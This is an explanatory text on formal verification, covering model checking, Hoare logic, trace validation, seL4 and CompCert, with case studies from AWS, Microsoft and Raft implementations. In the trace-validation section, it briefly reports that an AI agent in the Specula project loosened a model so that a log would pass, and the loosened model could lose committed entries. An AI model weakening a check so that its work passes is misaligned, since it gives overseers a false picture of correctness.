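Engineers at Amazon Web Services proved that a library of C code, which supports the company's encryption software among other things, uses memory safely. They used CBMC, a tool that checks every run of a function up to some bound. Each of the 169 proofs is a short C program that sets up the inputs, calls one function and checks the result. Amazon published the code and proofs, and Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting the proofs to other tools. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes six errors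 in the specifications, at least three of which were at least two years old.

One was a vacuous check. Part of a proof about a priority queue applied only if a number was both less than b − 5 and at least b + 5, which is impossible. The engineer had written "and" instead of "or", so the check never ran. To catch such errors, Amazon's method included code review and a code coverage report, which lists the lines that a proof exercises. The report showed that this check never ran, but apparently nobody noticed. Priya and colleagues point out that lines can go unused for good reasons, so a coverage report can't simply be marked pass or fail. They used their own tool to test whether each check was reachable.

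That test also led them to a more consequential error. C programs request memory by calling malloc, a function that can fail if no memory is left. Priya and colleagues at first assumed that it never fails, and their tool warned that some checks were vacuous. When they allowed malloc to fail, one proof broke. The counterexample revealed a mistake in the rule for a well-formed data buffer. The rule accepted an empty buffer that was recorded as having room for data but had no memory behind it. Ordinary tests that used the rule had missed the mistake because every correct buffer also satisfies the weaker rule. After hearing about the mistake, Amazon reviewed all its CBMC proofs and found and fixed numerous other problems.

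Another proof concerned a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the product is too large to store. When the function reported an error, the proof checked that the sum of the numbers, not their product, was too large. To save computing time, the engineers had allowed only two values for the first number, zero and the largest possible one. The wrong check happens to succeed for those values. Priya and colleagues used a faster tool, lifted the restriction and got a counterexample. For instance, 2⁴⁰ × 2⁴⁰ is too large for 64 bits, but 2⁴⁰ + 2⁴⁰ fits.

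Amazon then replaced the faulty check with one built into CBMC. But when engineers compile the library for CBMC, the multiplication function also calls that check. The corrected proof therefore compares the check with itself and covers none of the code that customers run.

Priya and colleagues write that they found no new bugs in the library, but in the appendix they describe a function, meant to check whether a block of memory is all zeros, that can give the wrong answer under the rules of C. CBMC never checked this code because it was given a substitute. It is unclear whether the fault affects the library in actual use. Overall, the code had far fewer known errors than its specifications. Researchers have also found specification errors in verified distributed systems.

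Priya and colleagues say they don't know what errors remain. They found each error because two things engineers had written conflicted, such as a check and the conditions for reaching it, or a rule and the code that should obey it. A specification that is wrong throughout causes no such conflict. Suppose the engineer misheard the building's manager and wrote "fifty wrong codes" instead of "five" everywhere. The table can still have no gaps or overlaps, some runs can trigger the lockout rule, the specification can rule out every mutant, and the finished lock can pass every test. But an intruder gets fifty guesses, and the engineer will discover the mistake only by telling the manager this and asking whether it is acceptable.

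## Checking a design by exploring its states

Suppose the building gets a second keypad lock at the back door, and both locks share one counter of wrong codes. To record a wrong code, a lock's program reads the counter, adds 1 and writes the result back. If both programs read 3 before either writes, both write 4, and one wrong code goes unrecorded. Two intruders, one at each door, could get extra guesses this way. Each program works correctly by itself, and a tester might press keys for weeks without producing the timing that causes the error.

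*Model checking* finds faults in a design by automatically searching all its reachable states for a violation of a property. An engineer writes the design as a small model, often before anyone writes the program.

### Two programs and two flags

The lock programs must never update the counter at the same time, a requirement called *mutual exclusion*. One idea is to give each program a flag that the other can read. To update the counter, a program raises its flag, waits until the other flag is down, makes the update and lowers its flag. In *Dijkstra Book Chapter on Concurrent Algorithms*, Lamport (2021) calls this the one-bit protocol and describes several algorithms that build on it.

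In the model, each program is idle, waiting or updating, and its flag is up unless it is idle. Each step moves one program. The model checker starts with both programs idle, works out every possible next state, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more:

| State | Front door | Back door | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | idle | idle | 2, 3 |
| 2 | waiting | idle | 4, 6 |
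| 3 | idle | waiting | 5, 6 |
| 4 | updating | idle | 1, 7 |
| 5 | idle | updating | 1, 8 |
| 6 | waiting | waiting | none |
| 7 | updating | waiting | 3 |
| 8 | waiting | updating | 2 |

Engineers state the properties in *temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". For the front door, the two properties are:

- Mutual exclusion: □ ¬(front is updating ∧ back is updating)
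- Eventual entry: □ (front is waiting ⇒ ◇ front is updating)

The first is a safety property, and it holds because none of the eight states has both programs updating, so no run of any length can reach such a state. The second is a liveness property, and it fails. If the front program raises its flag, and the back program raises its own before the front program checks for it, the design goes from state 1 to 2 to 6. Each program then waits for the other forever, which is a *deadlock*. The model checker prints this run as a counterexample.

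One repair is to make the back program give way. If the front flag is up, the back program lowers its own flag, waits for the front flag to go down and starts again. That removes the deadlock, but the back program can still wait forever if the front one keeps returning and its flag is up every time the back one checks. Lamport distinguishes *deadlock freedom*, where some waiting program eventually gets in, from *starvation freedom*, where every waiting program does. If both programs give way, they may raise and lower their flags in step forever. A model checker looks for failures like these by searching for a loop of states in which a program keeps waiting.

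Lamport's *A Simple Example* uses Peterson's algorithm to introduce model checking. The algorithm fixes both problems with a variable called "turn". After raising its flag, each program sets the turn to the other program. It then waits until the other flag is down or the turn is its own. Each program now has a fourth position, between raising its flag and setting the turn, so there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations. The design can reach 20 of them. None of these has both programs updating, and all have a next step.

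The back program also can't keep overtaking forever. The next time it tries to get in, it sets the turn to the front program. Only the front program can set it back, so the front program gets in first. This argument assumes *fairness*, which means that neither program stops forever while it can take a step.

The engineer also has to decide what counts as one step. If the original model let a program check the other flag and raise its own in a single step, state 6 would disappear from the model, but the real locks could still deadlock. In Lamport's first version of Peterson's algorithm, a program reads the other flag and the turn in one step. Lamport then splits this into two steps, and the checker confirms that both properties still hold.

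### When there are too many states

A system of ten parts with ten states each can have 10¹⁰ combined states. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, report that their model checker explored about a million states a minute. At that rate, checking 10¹⁰ states would take a week. Adding an eleventh part would increase that to ten weeks, and a twelfth to almost two years. This growth is called the *state explosion*. The simplest response is to check a smaller instance, such as one with three servers instead of ten. There are also three ways to avoid listing the states one by one.

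*Symbolic* model checking represents a whole set of states by a formula. In a system of ten parts with ten states each, "part 1 is in its third state" describes a billion states. The checker starts from a formula for the initial states and computes formulas for everything reachable within one step, two steps and so on, until the formula stops changing. This works well if the reachable states follow a regular pattern, but otherwise the formula can become as unmanageable as a list of the states.

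*Bounded* model checking looks only for failures within some number of steps, k. It makes k + 1 copies of the model's variables, one for each moment, and builds a formula that is true when the first copy is an initial state, each later copy follows from the previous one by a legal step, and at least one copy shows a failure. A SAT solver then either finds true/false values for the variables that make the formula true or determines that none exist. For the two flags, the solver finds no failure with k = 1 and finds the deadlock with k = 2. With k = 3 the search covers all eight states, so it is a full proof of mutual exclusion. For a large design, nobody may know how big k has to be for a full proof.

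Short searches find many bugs. In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote models of 48 open-source systems, and model checking led to the discovery of 200 bugs. Half of the failing runs had nine steps or fewer, and 90% had at most 18. These lengths partly reflect the method, because most of the bugs came from searches that try short runs first and stop when time runs out. The figures therefore can't show how many bugs remain that only longer runs would reveal.

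The third way is to prove an invariant by checking single steps, as in the division program. An invariant is *inductive* if every step from a state that satisfies it leads to a state that also satisfies it. The check only has to consider one step at a time, however long the run is.

A true property can fail this check. Mutual exclusion in the original protocol fails because of a state in which the front program is updating with its flag down while the back program waits. Only one program is updating, so the property holds, but the back program finds the front program's flag down and may start updating too. The design never reaches this state, but the one-step check doesn't rule it out because it assumes only the property itself. Adding "and any program that is waiting or updating has its flag up" to the property excludes the state. The combined statement is inductive, and it implies mutual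 exclusion.

Finding the missing part can be hard. Raft is a protocol that lets several servers keep identical copies of a log, even when some crash. It divides time into numbered terms, and a server becomes leader for a term by winning votes from a majority of servers. "No term has two leaders" is true but not inductive. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang et al., 2026) describes a proof that adds two facts: every leader has votes from a majority, and no server votes for two candidates in one term. Any two majorities share at least one server, so if a term had two leaders, that server would have voted for both.

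### Where it pays: Amazon

Model checking suits protocols and other concurrent designs. Such a design can often be described in a few hundred lines, and its failures depend on timing that is hard to reproduce in a test. Model checking is best done early, when a fix means changing the model instead of a running service.

The best-known industrial account is *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, by Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015). Amazon's engineers wrote models in TLA+, Lamport's language for describing designs as states and steps, or in PlusCal, a notation closer to ordinary code that a tool translates into TLA+. They checked them with a model checker called TLC. By 2015, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. The article gives details for these:

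| System and part | Lines in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 storage, network algorithm | 804 | two bugs, then others in proposed optimisations |
| S3 storage, moving data in the background | 645 | one bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB database, replication and group membership | 939 | three bugs |
| EBS disks, volume management | 102 | three bugs |
| Internal lock manager, data structure | 223 | more confidence, but missed a liveness bug |
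| Internal lock manager, replication | 318 | one bug, and confirmation that an optimisation was safe |

One of the DynamoDB bugs could lose customers' data. The shortest run that triggers it has 35 steps, in which failures and recoveries interleave with other work. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed it. Even if only two things could happen at each step, there would be 34 billion runs of that length, so it's not surprising that testers never hit it. The lock manager's model missed a bug simply because nobody had checked liveness.

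Newcombe and colleagues also describe a kind of failure that the method couldn't catch for them. If a server slows down briefly, its clients may time out and try again, which adds load and slows it further. The service can become useless to customers even though no step in its design is wrong. Ten years later, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai count such failures among the main causes of outages in cloud systems. Amazon now studies them by simulation.

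The two accounts differ on how hard TLA+ is to learn. In the 2015 account, engineers at all levels got useful results after two to three weeks. But Brooker and Desai report that many struggled once its use spread beyond the first teams, perhaps because the early users were keener. Amazon therefore turned to P, an existing language in which engineers describe a design as state machines that send each other messages. It has developed P further since 2019. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that a read always returns the latest write, and found several design bugs early. Engineers also used models in P and TLA+ to find a way to commit a transaction in the Aurora database with one and a half network round trips instead of two.

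### Comparing the running system with the model

Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how anyone knows that the code matches the checked design. Newcombe and colleagues answer, "we do not know." The programmer may have misread the design, or the model may leave out something important.

*Trace validation* narrows this gap. The program writes a log of its steps, and a tool checks whether any run of the model fits the log. Suppose the log from the locks shows that the front program raised its flag, then the back program raised its flag, and then the front program started updating. The first two steps lead to state 6, which has no next state, so no run of the model fits the log. Either the program ignores the other flag, or the model or the log is wrong. In 2023, Amazon built a tool called PObserve that does this for models written in P, both in testing and in production.

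Howard and colleagues used the method on Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which keeps copies of a tamper-evident ledger on several servers. Its protocol began as Raft, but the engineers had changed it so much that no existing proof covered it. Howard's team wrote a TLA+ model and added 15 logging statements to the code. The logs omit some events, such as lost messages, so TLC has to work out what happened in between. The check needed only one run of the model that fit the log, and searching for a single run reduced the time for one log from about an hour to under a second. Most of the work took two engineer-months.

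They found six serious bugs before any affected customers. In CCF, as in Raft, an entry is *committed* once a majority of servers have stored it, and no server may lose it after that.

| What the code did | Property broken | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| counted votes across the old and new groups of servers together when the group was changing | safety | model checking for 48 hours on 128 cores |
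| let a new leader commit entries from earlier terms too soon | safety | engineers comparing code and model |
| could commit entries after a follower had rejected them | safety | trace validation, then random simulation of the model |
| let a follower delete committed entries after an outdated message | safety | trace validation |
| let a follower confirm entries that might not match the leader's | safety | trace validation, during work on the previous bug |
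| let a departing server stop taking part too early | liveness | simulation, after engineers made the model more realistic |

The vote-counting bug can produce two leaders in the same term. Suppose servers 1 to 3 are handing over to servers 4 to 8. Five votes are a majority of all eight servers, so servers 4 to 8 can elect a leader by themselves. If servers 2 and 3 haven't heard of the change, they can elect another leader in that term with two votes out of three. CCF's operators happened to replace servers one at a time, which kept the bug from doing harm.

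Finding the third bug took both trace validation and simulation. Trace validation showed that a number which stayed fixed in the model could decrease in the code. The engineers changed one line of the model to match, and simulation then produced a run of 34 states that broke a main safety property. The fourth bug is a good argument for trace validation, because CCF's existing tests had been triggering it but their checks were too weak to detect it.

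Model checking covered about 100 million states of the CCF protocol, while the tests reached about 10,000 at most. Trace validation, which checks logs of real runs against the model, has the same limits as testing because it only covers runs that someone has logged. A model that allows too much will accept any log. In the *Specula* project, an AI agent made a model fit a log by letting a follower always overwrite the end of its own copy. The log then passed, and only model checking revealed that the altered model could lose committed entries.

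### What the Raft model leaves out

Hundreds of groups have implemented Raft, which has a TLA+ specification and a machine-checked proof. In 2026, Lim, Primi and Padhye of Antithesis, a company that sells a testing platform, reported bugs in every implementation they had tested. Their test ran three servers, sent them random commands while disrupting the network, and compared the servers' states after each command. In every case, the servers ended up disagreeing about which commands they had carried out, which Raft is supposed to prevent.

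They describe three bugs in HashiCorp Raft, which several widely used infrastructure tools rely on. The worst is a failure of mutual exclusion. The TLA+ specification treats each server as handling one message at a time. To save time, HashiCorp's program handles heartbeats, the messages by which a leader shows it is still there, in a separate thread that runs alongside the main one. Both threads use the variable that holds the current term:

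1. Server A leads term 5 and is about to write entry X to its log.
2. A heartbeat arrives from server B, which has won term 6. The separate thread changes A's current term to 6.
3. A's main thread, which still takes A for the leader, labels X with term 6 and sends it out.
4. B writes a different entry, Y, at the same place in the log, also labelled with term 6.

Raft treats two entries with the same position in the log and the same term as identical. The servers therefore don't detect the conflict, and some commit X while others commit Y.

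The other two bugs break liveness, and both are in features that the TLA+ specification doesn't cover. In one, a leader that tries to transfer leadership to another server can get stuck in a "transfer in progress" state. If it wins a later election, it rejects all requests until someone restarts it. In the other, a follower that has fallen behind receives a full copy of the leader's state but keeps its old log entries. Those entries conflict with what the leader sends next, so the leader sends the full copy again, and the cycle repeats forever.

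Lim concludes that even a machine-checked proof covers the model and not the implementation. That is true of Raft's TLA+ specification, but engineers can also prove properties of code directly. Trace validation could have caught the first bug, because the model has no step in which a server that never won term 6 creates an entry for that term. Someone would still have had to log a run in which the heartbeat arrived at just the wrong moment. To catch the other two bugs, engineers would first have had to add the missing features to the model.

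## Proving that code meets its specification

A model checker examines a design, but the program that people run may differ from it. To prove something about the program itself, an engineer has to reason about its text, one command at a time. Hoare introduced a notation for this in the 1969 paper that contains the division proof. People now write a *Hoare triple* as

{P} C {R}

where C is a piece of program, P is its *precondition* and R is its *postcondition*. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, R is true if and when C finishes.

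The rule for assignments works backwards from the postcondition. Suppose the lock's program executes n := n + 1, and the postcondition is n ≤ 5. The new n is the old n plus 1, so the postcondition holds afterwards exactly if n + 1 ≤ 5 holds beforehand. In general, the condition needed before x := e is the postcondition with e written in place of x.

In the 1970s Dijkstra turned rules like this into a method of calculation. The *weakest precondition* of C for R is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees that C finishes with R true:

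- For x := e, it is R with e in place of x.
- For C₁ followed by C₂, calculate it for C₂ first and use the result as the postcondition of C₁.
- For "if B then C₁ else C₂", the condition for C₁ must hold if B is true, and the condition for C₂ must hold if B is false.

For example, if n is a whole number, the command "if n < 5 then n := n + 1" with the postcondition n ≤ 5 has the weakest precondition n ≤ 5. If n < 5, the command adds 1 and the result is at most 5. Otherwise n doesn't change, so it must already be at most 5. Because the weakest precondition is the same as the postcondition, n ≤ 5 is an invariant of this command. To prove a triple, it is enough to show that its precondition P implies the weakest precondition. This implication is an ordinary formula with no program in it.

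Loops are the exception, because nobody can calculate backwards through an unknown number of iterations. Someone has to supply an invariant, as in the division proof, and it must be strong enough to imply the postcondition when the loop ends. Proving that the loop ends also requires a *termination measure*, which in the division program was the shrinking remainder.

### Binary search, step by step

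Suppose everyone in the building has their own code, and the lock stores the n codes in ascending order in a list a, at positions 0 to n − 1. To look up a code, called key, the program inspects the middle of the list and discards the half that cannot contain it. Apart from the value it returns for a missing key, this is the Java library version that Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, wrote about:

```
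low := 0
high := n − 1
while low ≤ high:
    mid := (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < key:       low := mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:  high := mid − 1
    else:                  return mid
return "not found"
```

The precondition is that the list is sorted. The postcondition is that the program either returns a position that holds the key, or returns "not found" and no position holds it. If more than one position holds the key, the program may return any of them. According to *a survey of binary search*, another well-known version has a stricter specification and always returns the last position that holds the key.

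The invariant is that 0 ≤ low, that high ≤ n − 1, and that every position holding the key lies between low and high.

1. At the start, low is 0 and high is n − 1, so every position lies between them.
2. The loop body runs only if low ≤ high. Then 2·low ≤ low + high ≤ 2·high, and halving gives low ≤ mid ≤ high. So mid is a real position, and it is safe to read a[mid].
3. If a[mid] < key, no position up to mid can hold the key, because the list is in order. Every position that holds it therefore lies between mid + 1 and high. That is the invariant with mid + 1 in place of low, which is what the assignment rule requires before low := mid + 1.
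4. If a[mid] > key, the same argument works in the other direction.
5. If they are equal, the program returns mid, which holds the key.
6. If the loop ends because low > high, no position lies between them. By the invariant, no position holds the key, so "not found" is correct.

The termination measure is high − low + 1, the number of positions still under consideration. It is at least 1 whenever the loop body runs, and each round eliminates at least position mid. At most half the positions remain after each round, so a list of a billion entries takes at most 30 rounds.

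### The sum that does not fit

Jon Bentley proved essentially this program correct in the book *Programming Pearls* and then tested it, but his version contained a bug that went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had put the same bug into Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

The mistake is in step 2, which is true of whole numbers but not of the 32-bit integers in the program. The largest of those is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If a sum is larger, Java subtracts 2³². With low at 1,500,000,000 and high at 2,000,000,000, the sum wraps round to −794,967,296, and mid is −397,483,648. Java then stops with an error, while a C program may read some unrelated piece of memory. This can happen only if the list has more than 2³⁰ entries, about a billion. (Bloch puts the threshold at exactly 2³⁰, but then the largest possible sum is 2³¹ − 2, which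 still fits.)

To expose the bug, the proof needs one more condition at the addition:

−2³¹ ≤ low + high ≤ 2³¹ − 1

The invariant does not imply this, so the proof fails, and the two values above are a counterexample. One repair is to add the precondition n ≤ 2³⁰. Another is to calculate the middle as low + (high − low)/2. The difference is between 0 and n − 1, and the final sum is between low and high, so neither overflows. Repairs also need checking. Bloch's first suggestion for C relied on the result of a signed overflow, which the C standard leaves undefined. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

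Hoare had anticipated the problem in his 1969 paper, which lists three ways a machine might handle a result that is too large: never finish the operation, return the largest number it can represent, or wrap round. The paper's nine axioms for arithmetic hold under all three, at least for nonnegative numbers, so the division proof applies to real machines. A proof that needs more than those axioms should state which kind of arithmetic it assumes.

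Bloch concludes that programs must be tested as well as proved correct. Testing is sensible, but the tests had also missed this bug, because nobody in the 1980s had a list of a billion entries. A proof about the machine's actual arithmetic would have caught it.

### Leaving the proof to a solver

Few programmers would write out a proof like this for every function, so Dafny, Verus (for programs in Rust) and SPARK (for a subset of the language Ada) leave most of the proof to a solver. The programmer writes the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants into the code. The tool then uses a method much like Dijkstra's to produce formulas called *verification conditions*, and uses an SMT solver to search for values that make each formula false. If none exist, the condition is proved. For the addition in binary search, the solver would look for numbers with 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ n − 1 and n ≤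 2³¹ − 1 but low + high > 2³¹ − 1, and it would quickly find some.

SPARK and Verus add such overflow conditions by default. Dafny accepts the original binary search because its ordinary integers have no upper limit. This is correct, since the programs it compiles also use integers of any size. But a programmer who translates the proved program by hand into Java, using 32-bit integers, reintroduces the bug.

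An example on the Dafny website shows why a programmer sometimes has to write a loop invariant. The program finds the whole-number square root of N by starting with r = 0 and adding 1 to r as long as (r + 1)² ≤ N. The postcondition is r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². The loop ends when its test fails, so N < (r + 1)², which is half of the postcondition. Dafny can't prove the other half, r² ≤ N, until the programmer adds it as an invariant, because after a loop Dafny assumes only the invariant and the failed test about r. The invariant holds at the start because 0 ≤ N, and each round preserves it because the loop test has just checked that (r + 1)² ≤ N.

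Many small programs don't need this help. The same page describes an experiment in which researchers removed all the hints from 326 Dafny programs, and 243 still verified.

It is hard to predict which programs will need help. No algorithm can decide every formula that multiplies integer variables together, so solvers rely on rules of thumb for those. A statement such as "for every i below mid, a[i] ≤ a[mid]" gives a separate fact for each i, and the solver has to guess which of them will be useful. A bad guess can produce useless facts until time runs out. The guesses can depend on incidental details such as the order of the formulas or the version of the solver, so a harmless edit elsewhere in the file can turn a one-second proof into a timeout. The tool is still sound, since a timeout is not a proof, but a team can lose days to the problem. Programmers limit it by splitting proofs into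 small lemmas and hiding facts that the solver doesn't need.

### Pointers and separation logic

Hoare wrote that pointers, along with a few other features, "present real difficulty". A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and two pointers can hold the same address. Suppose a program uses p for the front door's counter and q for the back door's, which contains 3. If the program writes 0 to the counter at p, the counter at q still contains 3 only if p and q hold different addresses. Hoare's assignment rule assumes that different names refer to different things, so it gives the wrong answer when they don't. A proof could state that every pair of pointers differs, but ten pointers would require 45 such statements.

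John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed *separation logic* around 2000 to deal with this. It writes p ↦ 3 for "p is the address of a cell that contains 3". The formula P ∗ Q means that the memory divides into two separate parts, one satisfying P and the other satisfying Q. So (p ↦ 2) ∗ (q ↦ 3) already implies that p and q differ. The main benefit is the *frame rule*:

from {P} C {R}, conclude {P ∗ F} C {R ∗ F}

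Here F can be any statement about the rest of memory, as long as it doesn't mention variables that C changes. A programmer who has proved that a command resets the counter at p can add "∗ (q ↦ 3)" to both sides without looking at the command again, so a function's proof only has to mention the memory the function uses.

The same idea helps with programs that do several things at once, because an engineer can verify threads one by one if each owns a separate part of memory. In the HashiCorp bug, the main thread depended on the current term staying the same, but another thread could change it. Separation logic would have allowed the main thread to depend on that only if it owned the variable, so the proof would have failed. Rust's compiler already enforces similar ownership rules in most code, so Verus has much less to prove.

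### Finding invariants automatically

*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, needs no invariants from the programmer. It finds them itself by considering only invariants of a simple form. The simplest form is an interval for each variable. Suppose a program clears a list with positions 0 to 9:

```
i := 0
while i < 10:
    a[i] := 0
    i := i + 1
```

1. When the program first reaches the loop test, i lies in the interval [0, 0].
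2. After one round i may also be 1, which gives [0, 1], and another round gives [0, 2]. Some loops would need a billion such steps, so the analyser soon stops counting and assumes that the upper end can grow without limit: [0, ∞). This is *widening*. The result may be too large, but it leaves nothing out.
3. The body runs only if i < 10, so inside the body i lies in [0, 9]. Every write to a[i] is within the list.
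4. After the addition, i lies in [1, 10]. Together with the starting value, that gives [0, 10] at the loop test, which replaces [0, ∞).

The analyser has found the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ 10 and proved that the program never writes outside the list. Now suppose the program copies the list into another one, b, in reverse order:

```
i := 0
j := 10
while i < 10:
    j := j − 1
    b[j] := a[i]
    i := i + 1
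```

The program writes to positions 9, 8 and so on down to 0, so it is correct. But in the analysis, the lower end of j's interval drops each round, and widening turns the interval into (−∞, 10]. No test on j restores a lower limit, so the analyser gives a false alarm that b[j] may lie before the start of the list. The program is safe because i + j is always 10 at the loop test, which separate intervals for i and j can't express. Analysers can also track limits on sums and differences of pairs of variables, which would remove this alarm but takes more computing time.

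The original binary search would rightly trigger an alarm too, because low and high can both be close to 2³¹. Someone has to examine each alarm, so a tool that raises thousands of false ones is of little use. Developers can reduce false alarms by tuning an analyser to one kind of software, as they did for the flight software that Airbus checks with static analysis.

### From specification to C code: seL4

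A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. To rule that out, engineers have to compare it with a full specification, which is often too abstract to compare with the code in one step. They write intermediate descriptions and prove that each one *refines* the one above, meaning that the more abstract description allows everything the more detailed one can do.

The best-known example is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that has full access to the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe how they proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle. They used three layers. One of the kernel's jobs is to choose which thread, or running task, gets the processor next, and each layer describes this in more detail:

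| Layer | Size | How the kernel chooses the next thread |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, translated from 5,700 lines of Haskell | the first ready thread in the highest-priority queue that has one |
| Implementation | 8,700 lines of C | the same search, written with arrays and pointers |

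The proof relates the states of two neighbouring layers. For example, it relates a set of ready threads in the abstract specification to particular queues in the executable one. It then shows that whenever two states are related and the detailed layer takes a step, the abstract layer can take a step that leads to related states again, so the abstract layer can match a run of any length. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

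An engineer can therefore prove a property of the abstract specification, which is about a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation, and conclude that the C code has it too. This works for any property that a Hoare triple can express, but not for secrecy. For example, a specification might let the lock take between one and two seconds to refuse an entry code. A lock that takes longer, within those limits, when the first digit is right refines that specification but helps an intruder guess the entry code.

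The theorem covers every possible behaviour of the programs running on the kernel, including malicious ones. It implies that the kernel never crashes, never follows an invalid pointer and always finishes a request. In 2009 the proof depended on the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and the kernel's start-up code being correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says that 1,200 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C were start-up code, so the proof covered the other 7,500.

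### What the seL4 proof found and cost

Students using the kernel and people adapting it to a second type of processor had already found 16 defects in the code. Proving the C code correct turned up another 144. Most were simple slips, but many of them could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For example, the interrupt controller returns 255 to signal that no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code checked for 0. The C code had no deep faults left because the proof about the two specifications had already exposed them. That proof led to about 500 changes in the specifications, about half of them related to bugs in the algorithms or the design.

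The kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write. Its proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that this is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of C. Klein and colleagues expected that the proof for a similar kernel would take only 6 person-years. Most of the effort went into the first refinement, and 80% of that went into invariants, because every operation in the kernel has to preserve every invariant.

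For the same reason, the number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much work a later change will take. Adding a call that combined several existing ones took a day to program and less than a week to prove. Another new feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

### What has happened to seL4 since

Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the proof has grown to well over a million lines. It now includes proofs that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. The compiler no longer has to be trusted, because a separate tool proves that the machine instructions GCC produces behave as the proof assumes the C code does. The kernel runs in defence systems and in electric cars made by NIO. The proofs still cover only a single processor core. Heiser expected the proof of a version with strict time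 limits for each task to be finished in 2027. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announces that its main proof is already complete for RISC-V processors, and that the security proofs are complete for 64-bit Arm.

One of the proof's assumptions has failed in practice. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical bug in the kernel for 32-bit Arm processors, including configurations with a proof. A program with enough privileges could crash the kernel by requesting a cache operation on memory that was no longer accessible. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof assumes that cache operations work correctly. Klein and colleagues said in 2009 that they relied on ordinary testing for these operations. For the next release, 17.0.0, developers audited code that the proofs don't cover and fixed further security problems, some of which Anthropic had reported.

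The notes for version 16 also warn about a bug similar to the binary search bug, in libraries that run on top of the kernel. A library might test whether an address lies in a block of memory by checking that the address is less than the block's start plus its size. If the block reaches the end of a 32-bit memory, that sum is 2³², which wraps round to 0, so no address passes the test. The notes recommend comparing the address with the last address in the block instead.

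### From C code to machine instructions: CompCert

GCC's output has to be checked again for every new version of the kernel. The alternative is to prove the compiler correct once, for all programs. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes how CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, came with such a proof. The theorem is:

If CompCert compiles the source program S into the program C, and S has a behaviour B that does not "go wrong", then C also has behaviour B.

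A behaviour consists of the program's inputs and outputs and whether it stops. A program goes wrong if it does something undefined, such as reading outside a list. The theorem doesn't cover programs that go wrong, so someone has to rule out such errors separately. For example, CompCert defines the result of an overflowing addition, so low + high becomes −794,967,296. But the program goes wrong when it then reads a[mid], and the theorem gives no guarantee from that point.

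The theorem also doesn't guarantee that CompCert will compile anything. It shows only that the compiler never silently produces incorrect code, and as Leroy points out, a compiler that rejects every program would satisfy it. Testing has to show that the compiler is useful.

CompCert translates a program in 14 passes. For each pass, the proof matches the steps of the program before the pass with its steps after, much as in seL4. One pass decides which values to keep in the processor's few registers. The method for choosing these values is hard to prove correct, so Leroy left it unproved and wrote a small checker that tests each result. The checker mainly checks that two values never share a register if the program still needs both. Leroy proved the checker correct, so a bug in the unproved part can stop compilation but cannot lead to incorrect code.

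The whole development took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. About 14% of the lines were the compiler and 76% were proof. On a small set of test programs, the compiled code was on average 12% slower than code compiled by GCC at its second optimisation level.

Speed has remained the main obstacle. Monniaux and Six (2021) mention in *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* that seL4 was too slow when compiled with CompCert. They added an optimisation that moves repeated calculations out of loops. As with the registers, unproved code looks for invariants, and a proved checker confirms that they are inductive.

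CompCert now handles almost all of C and also produces code for ARM, RISC-V and x86 processors. According to the CompCert website, it was qualified in March 2026 for use with a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. The proof doesn't cover every part of the compiler, and researchers have found errors in some of the unproved parts. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines where incorrect code could still come from.

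### Choosing a level of proof

The lock's counter, which wraps from 255 back to 0, shows why the choice of properties matters. C allows a single byte to wrap, so a proof that the program never crashes would succeed. An attempt to prove the rule "after five wrong codes, accept no code until a manager resets the lock" would fail and reveal the bug, but only if somebody had thought to state that rule. Proving full functional correctness means checking everything the program does against a complete specification, so it also catches faults that nobody thought to look for.

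Full proofs make the most sense for small programs that many others depend on, such as kernels and compilers. With AI systems, writing such proofs now takes much less work than it did for seL4 and CompCert.

| What to prove | Typical tool | Effort | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crashes: no overflow, division by zero or access outside a list | abstract interpretation, or SPARK | few or no annotations, but someone has to examine every alarm | whether the results are right |
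| Selected properties, such as the lockout rule | Dafny, Verus or SPARK | preconditions, postconditions and invariants for the functions involved, plus time spent on proofs that fail unpredictably | everything that nobody stated as a property |
| Full functional correctness | a proof assistant such as Isabelle or Rocq, usually with refinement | about 20 person-years for seL4 and 3 for CompCert | whether the specification gives people what they need, and whether the trusted base is correct |

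## Having AI systems write specifications and proofs

Language models can now do much of the work that made the seL4 proof so expensive, and they can also write specifications and code.

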